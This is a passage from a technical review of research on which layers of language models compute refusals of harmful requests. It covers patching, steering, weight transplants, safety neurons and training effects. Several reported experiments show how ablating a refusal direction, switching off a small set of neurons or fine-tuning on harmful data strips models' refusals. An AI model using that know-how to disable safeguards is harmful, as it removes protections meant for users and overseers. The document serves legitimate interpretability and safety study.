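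Growth in the difference between refused and answered cases supports the late-layer view. Its length rose from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, and it was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The harm signal also predicted the reply poorly. Even at its best layer, 9, refused and answered cases differed along it by only 0.95 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a refused case would score higher than an answered one only about 75% of the time.

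The near-right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study measured the harm direction in the prompt and the refusal direction in the model's output, and measuring at a different token can by itself rotate a direction considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found the harm and refusal directions most alike at about layer 12 (0.38, where higher means less alike) and least alike in layers 20 to 28 (0.63 to 0.88). The late separation therefore isn't unique to Sarvam-30B, but in both models it could partly reflect the wording of the coming reply. The growth in length has a similar explanation.

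An intervention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B provides stronger evidence. The study estimated that this layer's experts push strongly towards refusal and its attention pushes almost as strongly against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless requests. The model became only slightly worse at predicting text in general.

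If the intervention had simply made words of apology more likely, it should have affected harmless requests too. Its selectivity means that the last layer still contained something that distinguished harmful requests, even when the model was going to answer them, and that the outcome at that layer could still be either a refusal or an answer. Of the late-layer results, this one best withstands the objection that changing a late layer alters any output. However, the model was also drawing on text it had already written, which complicates the result.

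The two sides can cite the same study because they mean different things by "decide". The harm signal has most of its influence before or around the middle of the network, but whether the model refuses or answers can remain unsettled until the last layer. The title of *Decided Upstream, Written Late* uses "decided" for the earlier influence of the harm signal, but a decision that the last layer can so easily reverse is not settled in the ordinary sense.

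Results from a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, support the part of this account about late layers. In that model, the experts in layer 47 push towards refusal, and attention in layer 40 pushes against it with equal estimated strength. The steering sweep covered only Sarvam-30B, so the evidence for the part about middle layers comes from one model.

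## Which layers' weights carry refusal

Activation patching and steering change a model's activations, which differ with every request. Other studies examine where safety training changed the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. The layers it changed most may not be the ones that detect harm. Base models can already distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones, so safety training may only have had to connect an existing harm signal to a refusal. In that case, training would barely change the weights of the layers that detect harm.

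Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when a × b is above 5, where a comes from an early layer that detects harm and b comes from a later layer that responds to it. For a harmful request, a = 2 and b = 1 before safety training. Training raises b to 4 and leaves a unchanged, so the score rises from 2 to 8 and the model refuses. Copying the trained model's early layer into the model from before safety training changes nothing, because the two layers are identical. But disabling the early layer in the trained model sets a to 0, so the score falls to 0 and the model stops refusing. Both results are correct, even though the first suggests that the early layer is irrelevant and the second suggests that it is essential.

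### Moving weights between twin models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model (the donor) into a matched model without that training (the recipient), then counted refusals. They tested two pairs. The first donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, and its recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model. The second donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama model, and its recipient was the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

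From each of three benchmarks, they kept 30 harmful requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered. A transplant that carried over all of the donor's refusal behaviour should therefore produce close to 30 refusals. They checked all the replies by hand. The three numbers in each cell are refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench:

| Weights copied | Qwen-based pair | Llama pair |
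|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Attention in all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLPs in all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. The gap was wider on a larger set of 100 harmful requests, which Zong and colleagues tested only in the Qwen-based pair. On that set, MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and attention weights transferred 8. MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. On 100 harmless requests chosen in the same way, the hybrid with the donor's MLP weights refused 33, while the hybrid with the donor's attention weights refused 2.

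However, MLPs have roughly seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen-based models and four times as many in Llama-3.1-8B. Per weight, attention transferred about as many refusals as the MLPs in the Qwen-based pair. In the Llama pair, the MLPs transferred 42 refusals across the three benchmarks and attention only 5, a larger gap than the difference in size would suggest.

Refusal might still depend on attention even if the count for attention is low. The donor's attention weights might carry a stronger harm signal to the end of the prompt, where the recipient's own MLPs would fail to turn it into a refusal.

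### How far "mid-network" fits

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They added to the recipient whichever of the donor's blocks produced the most refusals, then the best of the remaining blocks, and so on. They ran this search for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and the block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. They conclude that the weights behind refusal are concentrated in the middle of the network.

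They number layers from zero, so this block runs from 29% to 43% of the way through the Qwen-based model and from 25% to 38% of the way through Llama. It crosses the boundary between the early and middle thirds, and in Llama most of it is in the early third.

The block came first in all six comparisons, but the margins were tiny. In the Qwen-based pair, the block alone produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, against 6 for the next best, and 10 on AdvBench, against 9. On SGXSTest, it tied with four other blocks at 3. In the Llama pair, it produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals on the same three benchmarks. When blocks tied, the search chose the one that gave more safe answers of other kinds. The models' output was also partly random, so a second run could easily reverse a lead of one refusal.

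On the larger set of requests, layers 8 to 11 gave 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23, which are well past the middle third, gave 11. The same block repeatedly ranked first, which is still some evidence in its favour. But the three searches within each pair used the same two models, so the six results are not independent.

Transplanting whole layers, including attention, gives even less support to the idea that the middle layers carry refusal. In the Llama pair, the middle five layers transferred no refusals, while the first half transferred up to 18 and the second half at most 2. The pattern differed in the Qwen-based pair, where the second half transferred at least as many refusals as the first, with 44 compared to 24 on the larger set. The middle five layers had no advantage on that set, transferring 8 refusals, the same number as the first five and the last five.

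Half of a model may transfer 18 refusals when five of its layers transfer one or none because some refusals need changes in several layers at once. In the invented example, suppose instead that a and b both start at 1 and training raises both to 3. Copying either layer alone gives a score of 3, too low for a refusal, but copying both gives 9. The Llama results show a similar pattern. On TwinPrompt, the eight MLP blocks produced 3 refusals in total when Zong and colleagues copied them one at a time, and 21 when they copied all eight together.

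Adding a block could also reduce refusals. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen-based hybrid refused 24 requests with six of the donor's blocks and 19 with all seven. The drop was smaller on the larger set, from 64 to 61, and could be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that a layer could work against refusal. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, gives each layer a score that is positive if strengthening its weights increases refusals and negative if it reduces them.

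In the Llama experiments, the donor came from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper names the recipient only as Llama-3.1-8B. If that was the base model, the transplants carried general chat training as well as safety training, and the success of the first half would be weaker evidence about refusal.

### Finding and freezing "safety layers"

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* searched for the relevant layers within a single trained model, in two steps. The first step compares activations. The experimenters recorded the last token's vector at each layer and calculated the cosine for pairs of normal requests and for pairs with one normal and one malicious request. They then compared the average angles:

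gap = angle(normal, malicious) − angle(normal, normal)

For example, if the average cosines were 0.7 for mixed pairs and 0.9 for normal pairs, the angles would be about 46° and 26°, a gap of about 20°. The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, then widened quickly and levelled off. The layers where it widened served as a first estimate.

The second step uses the weights. The experimenters multiplied all the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted refusals on 731 harmless questions that sound alarming. They then extended the range one layer at a time. If strengthening one more layer increased over-refusal, they counted it as a safety layer. If over-refusal fell, they took the range to have passed its end. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* gives these ranges:

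| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

The paper calls all of these middle layers, but in both Llama models most of the range comes before the middle third. Both Llama ranges also include layers 8 to 11, the block that came first in the transplant searches. Two very different methods therefore point to the same part of similar models, slightly earlier than the middle-layer account suggests.

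Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to reproduce both steps. The first step worked well, with the gap opening at about the same layers for each of ten sets of harmful requests.

The second step did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so the replication used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Over-refusal in Llama-2 had several peaks, when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, and the peaks varied with the set of questions. In Llama-3, the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28. So only the activation part of the safety-layers result replicates. It shows where the activations for harmful and harmless requests start to differ, but not that the weights in those layers are responsible for refusal.

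*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* found no such gap in the base versions of the models and concluded that safety training creates the safety layers. (It could not check Phi-3, whose base version the developers had not released.) But in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in three base models with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in their safety-trained versions. Safety training may mainly have enlarged a difference that was already there but too small to show in the angles.

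If these layers hold the refusal mechanism, leaving their weights unchanged during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task often weakens a model's refusals, so *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing the safety layers while training the rest. It reports that this preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar performance on the new task.

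Lee and colleagues repeated the freezing with deliberately harmful training data. The four models refused more than 92% of harmful requests before training, but only between 0% and 19% after training with the published ranges frozen. Freezing those ranges worked no better in any of the four models than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Freezing was more useful when the data contained only a few harmful examples. In that test, Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the first up to a depth they had measured themselves, and all four models they tried refused more often than when the same number of final layers were frozen instead.

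To find what had changed inside the damaged models, they replaced one layer's entire state in Llama-3.1-8B with that of the undamaged model, at every token of the prompt and the reply. This restored refusal at about layer 15 (0.47 of the model's depth) or later. When they froze the first 18 layers and repeated the harmful training, replacing the state restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28, because the training had disrupted refusal through later weights.

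A model can lose a behaviour through changes to layers that did little to produce it, just as Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers other than those that patching had identified. So the safety layers may have been correctly identified even though freezing them failed.

### Safety neurons and the early layers

The first evidence that refusal depends mostly on early layers came from removing whole layers. The 2024 work on layer-specific editing found this dependence, then edited the early layers so that later ones would produce refusals instead of harmful text. But removing an early layer also disturbs every layer after it, which makes early layers look important for almost any behaviour.

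Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, made much smaller cuts. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, in either attention or an MLP. For a request x, the importance of a neuron in layer i is

importance = ‖hᵢ(x) without the neuron − hᵢ(x)‖

where hᵢ(x) is the layer's output. The neurons that exceeded a threshold for every harmful request in their set became the "safety neurons".

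Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by at most about 3 percentage points. The models lost little general ability. For example, Llama-2's average score on a knowledge test and a set of maths problems fell from 36.5 to 34.8.

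Zhao, Zhang and colleagues switched off the safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first. Refusal had almost completely broken down by layer 10 in Llama-2 and Mistral, and by layer 16 in Llama-3. When they started from the last layer instead, refusal broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were off.

This experiment turned off only the safety neurons in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, although *Panacea* describes it as disabling the layers themselves. The result is therefore better evidence about refusal than that description suggests. The model probably still understood requests, since it could answer test questions even with all its safety neurons off.

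Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first several layers handle safety. In Llama-3, however, these are the first 16 of 32 layers, which include half of the middle third. Their result is compatible with safety layers at 6 to 12, and the disagreement between the early-layer and middle-layer accounts is partly about what to call the same layers. The experiment counts against the view that refusal depends mainly on safety neurons in the second half of the network.

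The choice of requests affects which neurons qualify. The original method tests importance only on harmful requests, so a neuron that matters for reading any request would pass. Li, Su and colleagues ran the search with ten sets of harmful requests in four models and divided the number of neurons found with every set by the number found with at least one. The ratio was 0.48 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that every set gave the same neurons. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they removed neurons that were also important for ordinary requests. The measure is strict, since a neuron that narrowly misses the threshold with one of the ten sets counts as a disagreement. Even so, most of the neurons found with every set seem to be ones that the model also uses for harmless requests.

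### Did training build the mechanism or reuse one?

Transplants show which changes can carry refusal into another model, but not what the changed layers did beforehand. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) looked for matching neurons in base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each MLP neuron's activation at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest average differences between the two.

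Setting these neurons to zero in the chat models reduced refusals of harmful requests from 78–93% to 2–58%, and the replies remained coherent. The base models had neurons with similar differences in similar layers. But when the experimenters strengthened those neurons in examples such as a question about picking a lock, the base models changed what they wrote without refusing.

Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish requests into a mechanism for refusing them. However, most of the individual neurons are new. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared only 17 of their 200 neurons with the largest differences, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B shared only 28. This fits the evidence from OLMo-3, whose base model had no close counterpart to the refusal direction.

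Two details weaken the contrast between base and chat models. First, most of the base models refused so rarely that switching off neurons could hardly reduce refusals further, and the one that refused most, Qwen2.5-72B, did refuse less afterwards (21%, down from 35%). Second, the change in neurons isn't specific to refusal. For questions about capital cities, the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared only 29 of 200 neurons, so chat training may replace neurons of many kinds.

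In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 neurons for refusal were in the last three of 16 layers. The figures for capital cities and subject-verb agreement were similar, at 86.5% and 82.5%, so the refusal result is not strong support for the late-layer account. Differences between prompts evidently show up most strongly in the last layers whatever the task, which a study of refusal alone would have missed.

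Fine-tuning a model after its chat training can shift both the layer and the token position at which the refusal direction appears, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Findings about where refusal is computed may therefore hold only for the exact version of the model tested.

### Why the methods disagree

The findings contradict each other most directly on which components carry refusal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found 77% of Llama-2's safety neurons in attention, whereas Zong and colleagues found that refusal transfers mainly through MLPs.

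Part of the disagreement comes from how the neuron study measures importance. It scores an MLP neuron by how much the layer's output changes when the neuron is removed, and an attention neuron by how much the pattern of attention between tokens changes. These quantities have different scales, so a common threshold would not treat them equally. The published code instead takes the top 1,000 neurons from each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 from each of two MLP matrices, then keeps those that recur across requests. Different cut-offs could change the proportion of selected neurons that come from attention.

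The rest may be a real difference between what refusal needs and what safety training changed. In their 18 pairs of base and chat models, Weng and colleagues measured how much more each attention and MLP output raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They call this refusal writing. After training, it increased in the MLPs of all 18 pairs but in the attention of only 12. The harm signal did not become systematically easier to read. This suggests that attention gathers information about harm much as it did before training, while MLPs do more than before to turn that information into a refusal. Switching off attention neurons would then break refusal even if most of the important changes were in the MLPs.

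An intervention by Weng and colleagues supports this division of labour. They altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal scores at the end of the network. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much more of that shift than resetting the later attention outputs.

Their results for depth are harder to reconcile with the transplants. The final quarter of the network accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in base models and 64% in chat models. Yet in the Llama transplants, the second half of the donor's weights produced almost no refusals. A late layer can write more strongly towards refusal because its own weights have changed or because earlier layers send it a stronger signal, and the measure of refusal writing doesn't separate the two causes. The first half of the donor's weights produced up to 18 refusals with the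 recipient's second half left in place, so in that pair, at least, the recipient's late layers could already produce a refusal when they received the right input.

Like direct logit attribution, the measure overstates the role of layers close to the output, because it attributes to them effects that began in earlier layers. The neuron study is instead biased towards early layers, because switching off neurons there disrupts the input to every later layer. Its comparison with random neurons did not control for this, because those neurons were not restricted to the first 10 layers.

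Testing both methods on the same pair of models would help to separate these explanations. An experimenter could transplant equal numbers of changed weights from attention and MLPs at each depth into the original model, then restore the original weights at the same places in the safety-trained model. The transplants would show which changes are enough to produce refusal, and the restorations would show which are necessary for it.

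## Redundancy across layers and differences in training

Patches, ablations and transplants are ways of finding the layers that matter most for refusal. They can mislead if several layers do the same job, because the model can then lose any one of them and still refuse.

### Why the tests disagree

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when its refusal score is above 5. Three layers each add 6 to the score for a harmful request and nothing for a harmless one, so a harmful request scores 18. Removing any one contribution leaves 12, and the model still refuses, so no single layer is necessary. But copying one contribution into a harmless request raises its score from 0 to 6, and the model refuses, so each layer is sufficient. An experimenter will therefore find refusal in whichever layer they test first if they only add contributions, and in none of the three if they only remove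 them one at a time.

If each layer adds only 2, both results reverse. The harmful request scores 6, and removing one layer's contribution lowers it to 4, so the model no longer refuses. Adding one contribution to a harmless request gives 2, which is too low to cause a refusal. The layers combine in the same way as before, but the margin is smaller. A model may therefore appear to have a lot of redundancy when tested on blatantly harmful requests but none when tested on borderline ones.

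The score itself doesn't have this problem, because removing one layer lowers it by a third in both cases. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) calls components that combine this way "adders". The two tiny circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda use as examples can also have real counterparts: backup heads that work in parallel, and heads that depend on one another in sequence.

A true backup contributes little until another component fails and it takes over, so removing a single component hardly lowers the score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing a model's main circuit and testing which remaining components have become important. According to Ahmad and colleagues, earlier work found compensating components only in late layers because the usual measure works less well further from the output. The known examples are therefore poor evidence about whether middle layers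 have backups.

### Leaving out layer 12

In July 2026, an experimenter tested for redundancy across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A preliminary sweep had singled out layer 12 (relative depth 0.38) as the most effective place to intervene. The experimenter then computed a refusal direction at every layer and compared three interventions on 100 harmful prompts. A lower score means a weaker tendency to refuse:

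| Direction removed | Layers covered | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's own | All 32 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own | All except layer 12 | −0.96 |
| Layer 12's | All 32 | −3.67 |

Leaving out layer 12 made almost no difference, so the experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and no single layer is necessary.

However, layer 12 was still active in the model when the experimenter left it out of the intervention. The experimenter still removed the signal at layers 11 and 13, so anything layer 12 added lasted for only one layer. Even if layer 12 had written the entire refusal signal, the scores could have looked much the same, provided that the directions at layers 12 and 13 were similar. A test of redundancy would have to disable only layer 12. The preliminary sweep came closer to this, and it changed some replies, which wouldn't happen if the other layers could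 fully make up for the loss.

The score of −3.67 has a different explanation. Removing one direction everywhere stops every layer from using it, whereas removing a different direction at each layer can leave part of the signal behind. The result suggests that many layers use roughly the direction that is easiest to extract at layer 12, but it doesn't show that layer 12 computes most of the refusal decision.

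### Three layers or seven

Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction from every layer for simplicity. In an online discussion, their group said intervening on two or three middle layers could be just as effective. A reader who tried this on Qwen models saw only a slight effect with one to three layers, and needed seven or more to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

The group replied with a more detailed test on Qwen-1.8B, which has 24 layers. They removed the direction in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the end of the network, then repeated this with later and later starting layers. Removing it before about layer 14 or after about layer 17 added little. Removing it only in layers 14 to 17 (0.58 to 0.71 of the network's depth) was roughly as effective as removing it in every layer.

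Intervening on a single layer may not be enough because later layers can write the signal again. The number of neighbouring layers an intervention has to cover therefore roughly measures how many layers keep rewriting it. Four layers are a sixth of Qwen-1.8B, and seven would be a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B. The reader also centred each range on the layer that had supplied the direction. That layer may not be the centre of the range that matters, and a badly placed range has to be wider. Both results suggest that a limited band of layers can write the signal, rather than a single deciding layer or every layer.

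Even this pattern doesn't hold for every model. Another experimenter compared seven small chat models and found that removing one direction ended most refusals in Llama-3.1-8B but only about a fifth in Llama-3.2-1B. Combining directions from four neighbouring layers of the smaller model raised that share to about a third.

### Dormant features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for backups among the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features that ended the refusal when ablated. They succeeded for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama, but most of the features they identified were inactive on the prompts (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama).

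Prakash and colleagues ended refusals on about 280 prompts in Gemma and about 600 in Llama by ablating the full set of features, including inactive ones, but on only 103 and 372 by ablating just the active features. Ablating a feature that is already at zero should do nothing, so they infer that ablating the active features switches on dormant ones, which then keep the refusal going. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random active features, which ended refusals on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

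In Llama, about 74% of the dormant features became active at fixed tokens of the chat format, and about 97% of those did so at the token that begins every text. That token comes before the request, so attention can't bring it any information about what the user wants. The features that switched on there must have been responding to the ablation rather than the request, so they can't serve as backup detectors of harm. They could still influence the reply, because every later token can attend to the first one. In Gemma, strengthening such features at the first token made the model call meditation illegal and decline to discuss it. But Gemma's dormant features came on at a wider range of tokens, so they are more plausible backups.

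A second search looked for features that interact with the ones already found. In Llama, ablating only the new features ended refusals on 330 of 372 prompts. The old and new features seem to depend on each other, since ablating the new ones also greatly weakened many of the old ones. If the two groups could replace each other, ablating one should have had little effect. In Gemma, ablating the new features alone ended only eight refusals. According to the extended version, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), the second search stopped at layer 16 in Gemma (0.62) and layer 13 in Llama (0.41), so it could not have found interacting features in later layers.

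### Training a model to have backups

Ordinary chat models may contain several directions that can trigger refusal, but the extra directions give them little protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that removing just one direction sharply increased harmful answers in four such models. Coalson and Hong therefore tried to train five models, including Llama-3-8B, to refuse through other directions when one is removed.

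The training ran for ten rounds. In each round, they found a direction that the model needed in order to refuse, blocked it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them. For comparison, they trained a second version of Llama-3-8B, blocking only the newest direction in each round.

Adding directions to harmless requests had about the same effect on the two versions, with five of the ten directions bringing compliance below 80% in each. But with all ten directions removed, the comparison version answered 97% of harmful requests, while the version with backups answered 1%. Testing sufficiency alone would have made the two look about equally robust.

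The version with backups kept refusing without the ten directions, so they can't be its whole refusal mechanism. The last five were also barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. Still, the experiment shows that a model's redundancy depends partly on how developers train it. Where refusal is located could also depend on training.

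### One base model, three kinds of training

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning*: the model imitates example answers, including refusals.
- *Fine-tuning with reasoning*: the examples also include written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
- *Preference optimisation*, using a method called ORPO: the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

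They then computed a refusal direction at each layer of the nine resulting models and divided its length by the average length of the activation vectors there. This adjusts for the growth of the vectors with depth. The layers with the highest values were:

| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 22–27 (0.69–0.84) | Gradual rise | 22–27 (0.69–0.84) |
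| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 27–31 (0.64–0.74) | 22–26 (0.52–0.62) | Late layers |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 22–30 (0.61–0.83) | 31–35 (0.86–0.97) | 22–30 (0.61–0.83) |

The peak moved when the training changed, even with the same base model. In Gemma, the peak was in the middle third after training with reasoning and mostly above that third after supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen, training with reasoning had the opposite effect and moved the peak towards the output, so there is no simple rule about which training method favours which depth. Most of the layers that Nguyen and colleagues call "mid-layers" (22 to 27 and 22 to 30) are in the last third of the network.

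Some entries in the table are uncertain. Gemma's reasoning version had a second peak at layers 36 and 37, which the researchers left out when choosing layers to steer. In a shorter account of the study, they also report a different pattern for Llama, with a peak at layers 20 to 24 after supervised fine-tuning and no clear peak after the other two methods.

They also compared steering at the layers where the direction was relatively longest with steering at the layers, mostly later, where patching had the largest effect. In the supervised version of Qwen, moderate steering reduced harmful answers from 32.8% to 15.6% at the layers with the longest direction, but only from 31.2% to 29.6% at the layers where patching had the largest effect. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed at about 59%. Doubling the strength at the earlier layers cut harmful answers to 5.6% but also cut accuracy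 to 30%, close to guessing, so part of that improvement may come from damage to the model.

As in the Sarvam-30B sweep, using the same steering strength at every depth favours earlier layers. Even so, the result is another reason to be cautious about the late patching peaks.

### Redundant, or just spread out?

Nguyen and colleagues also patched individual MLPs and attention heads from harmless requests into harmful ones, and the results again depended on training. In the supervised version of Llama, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. In the version trained with reasoning, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal and had a normalised effect of 0.90.

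In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation gave a much more even pattern, with every tested component having an effect of 0.24 to 0.47. The paper calls this redundant, but the three-layer example suggests otherwise. If the components could replace one another, patching any one of them should have had almost no effect. Instead, the effects of the five MLPs and five heads add up to at least 2.4 times the whole difference between the two runs. Refusal in these models is spread across components, but they seem to depend on one another rather than act as backups.

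This part of the study can't show whether training also built different circuits in the middle layers. The researchers tested individual components only in the five layers where patching had the largest effect, and most of those were late layers.

The three training methods also differed in more than one respect. Preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts, while supervised fine-tuning used 20,000. The resulting models refused at very different rates. On a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, Gemma gave harmful answers 31.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7.9% after training with reasoning and never after preference optimisation. A larger margin in favour of refusal can change the results of ablation or patching, even if the same layers compute the refusal.

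The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so their activations at the end of the prompt came right before that reasoning rather than right before a refusal. Some of what looks like a distinct refusal circuit may therefore be preparation for writing the reasoning. This can't explain everything, because Llama often skipped the reasoning on openly harmful requests and its refusal direction still followed a different pattern.

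### How the wording of refusals shapes the mechanism

The example refusals themselves may also matter. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed refusal through the published training stages of OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers. The base model rarely refused. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused almost all of 60 harmful prompts, and removing its refusal direction had a noticeable effect. The effect was much larger after preference training, although the direction had hardly changed. In the final model, directions from layers 7 to 10 (relative depth 0.44 to 0.63) had the largest effect.

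At least one complete training recipe produces a refusal direction that works best in the middle third of the layers, and the later training stages seem to have strengthened it without moving it. The stages also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

Labunets also offers an explanation for why one direction can control so many refusals. When a model learns to start a reply with a particular word, training pushes its final activation along

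w(target) − average of w over the model's predicted words

where w is the readout vector for a word. If every example refusal begins with the same word, every example pushes in much the same direction. For a set of refusals, the variety of first words has a simple measure:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

The value is 1 if all the refusals start the same way and 4 if they are split equally among four openings. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals opened with the same apology, so they would score at most 91/87 ≈ 1.05.

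To test this, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the OLMo-2-1B chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words depending on the copy. Labunets compared the models at the earliest point in training when each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied first words, the difference between refused and ordinary prompts spread over more directions, and removing any single direction prevented fewer refusals.

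The finding that refusal depends on a single direction may therefore partly reflect the habit of starting every refusal with an apology. The experiment provides weaker evidence about depth, because it varied the number of directions and not the layers where they appear. The model had also learned to refuse before the experiment, so the new refusals may have built on an existing mechanism.

### Is the middle a result of training?

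If the training recipe influences where refusal is computed, refusal may be computed at mid-depth only in certain chat models, not in language models in general. The most direct evidence of this influence is that Gemma had different peaks after supervised fine-tuning and after training with reasoning. The weight transplants are also consistent with it, since the first half of the network carried most of the refusals in one pair of models but not in the other. Model size may also matter, because in Frank's comparisons the candidate gate was relatively deeper in the larger model of each pair.

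The middle layers could still play a role in refusal that training doesn't change. In Gemma, the refusal directions from all three methods became more alike in layers 13 to 21 (0.31 to 0.50), then less alike in later layers. Those middle layers might hold a harm signal that the base model already had, and each training method might connect that signal to refusal differently. But the directions converged much less in Llama, and only two of the three converged in Qwen.

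A better test would combine the designs of the two training studies. An experimenter could train copies of one base model on the same requests, each with a different method, and stop training each copy when it reached the same refusal rate. Patching all the copies at the same tokens, in both directions, would then show whether refusal depends on the same layers in each. If it did, the location would probably come from the architecture or from pretraining. If the layers differed, no result from a single chat model could establish that refusal is generally computed in the middle layers.

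## Refusals decided while the answer is being written

Most of the patching and probing experiments examine a model just before it starts to reply. But a model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. Within one pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Each new token is then fed back into the first layer, so the early layers can use something the late layers worked out in the previous pass. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its answer runs its middle layers another 200 times. A decision to refuse can build up over those passes, in which case a layer number alone doesn't locate it.

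### The first few words

Evidence from 2024 suggested that refusal training changed little beyond the opening of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. When they started its replies with the first words of one, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening.

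They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare the chat and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. As an invented example, suppose only "I" or "Sure" can come next. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, it is about 0.02. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

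Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses. Models also learn from feedback on their own replies, but nearly all their replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, so they get little feedback on what to do after any other opening. As a result, a chat model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it.

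All of this is compatible with the middle layers having a role in deciding refusals. The first word of a reply comes from a full pass through the network, including the middle layers, so if that word largely determines the rest of the reply, the layers that produce it matter even more.

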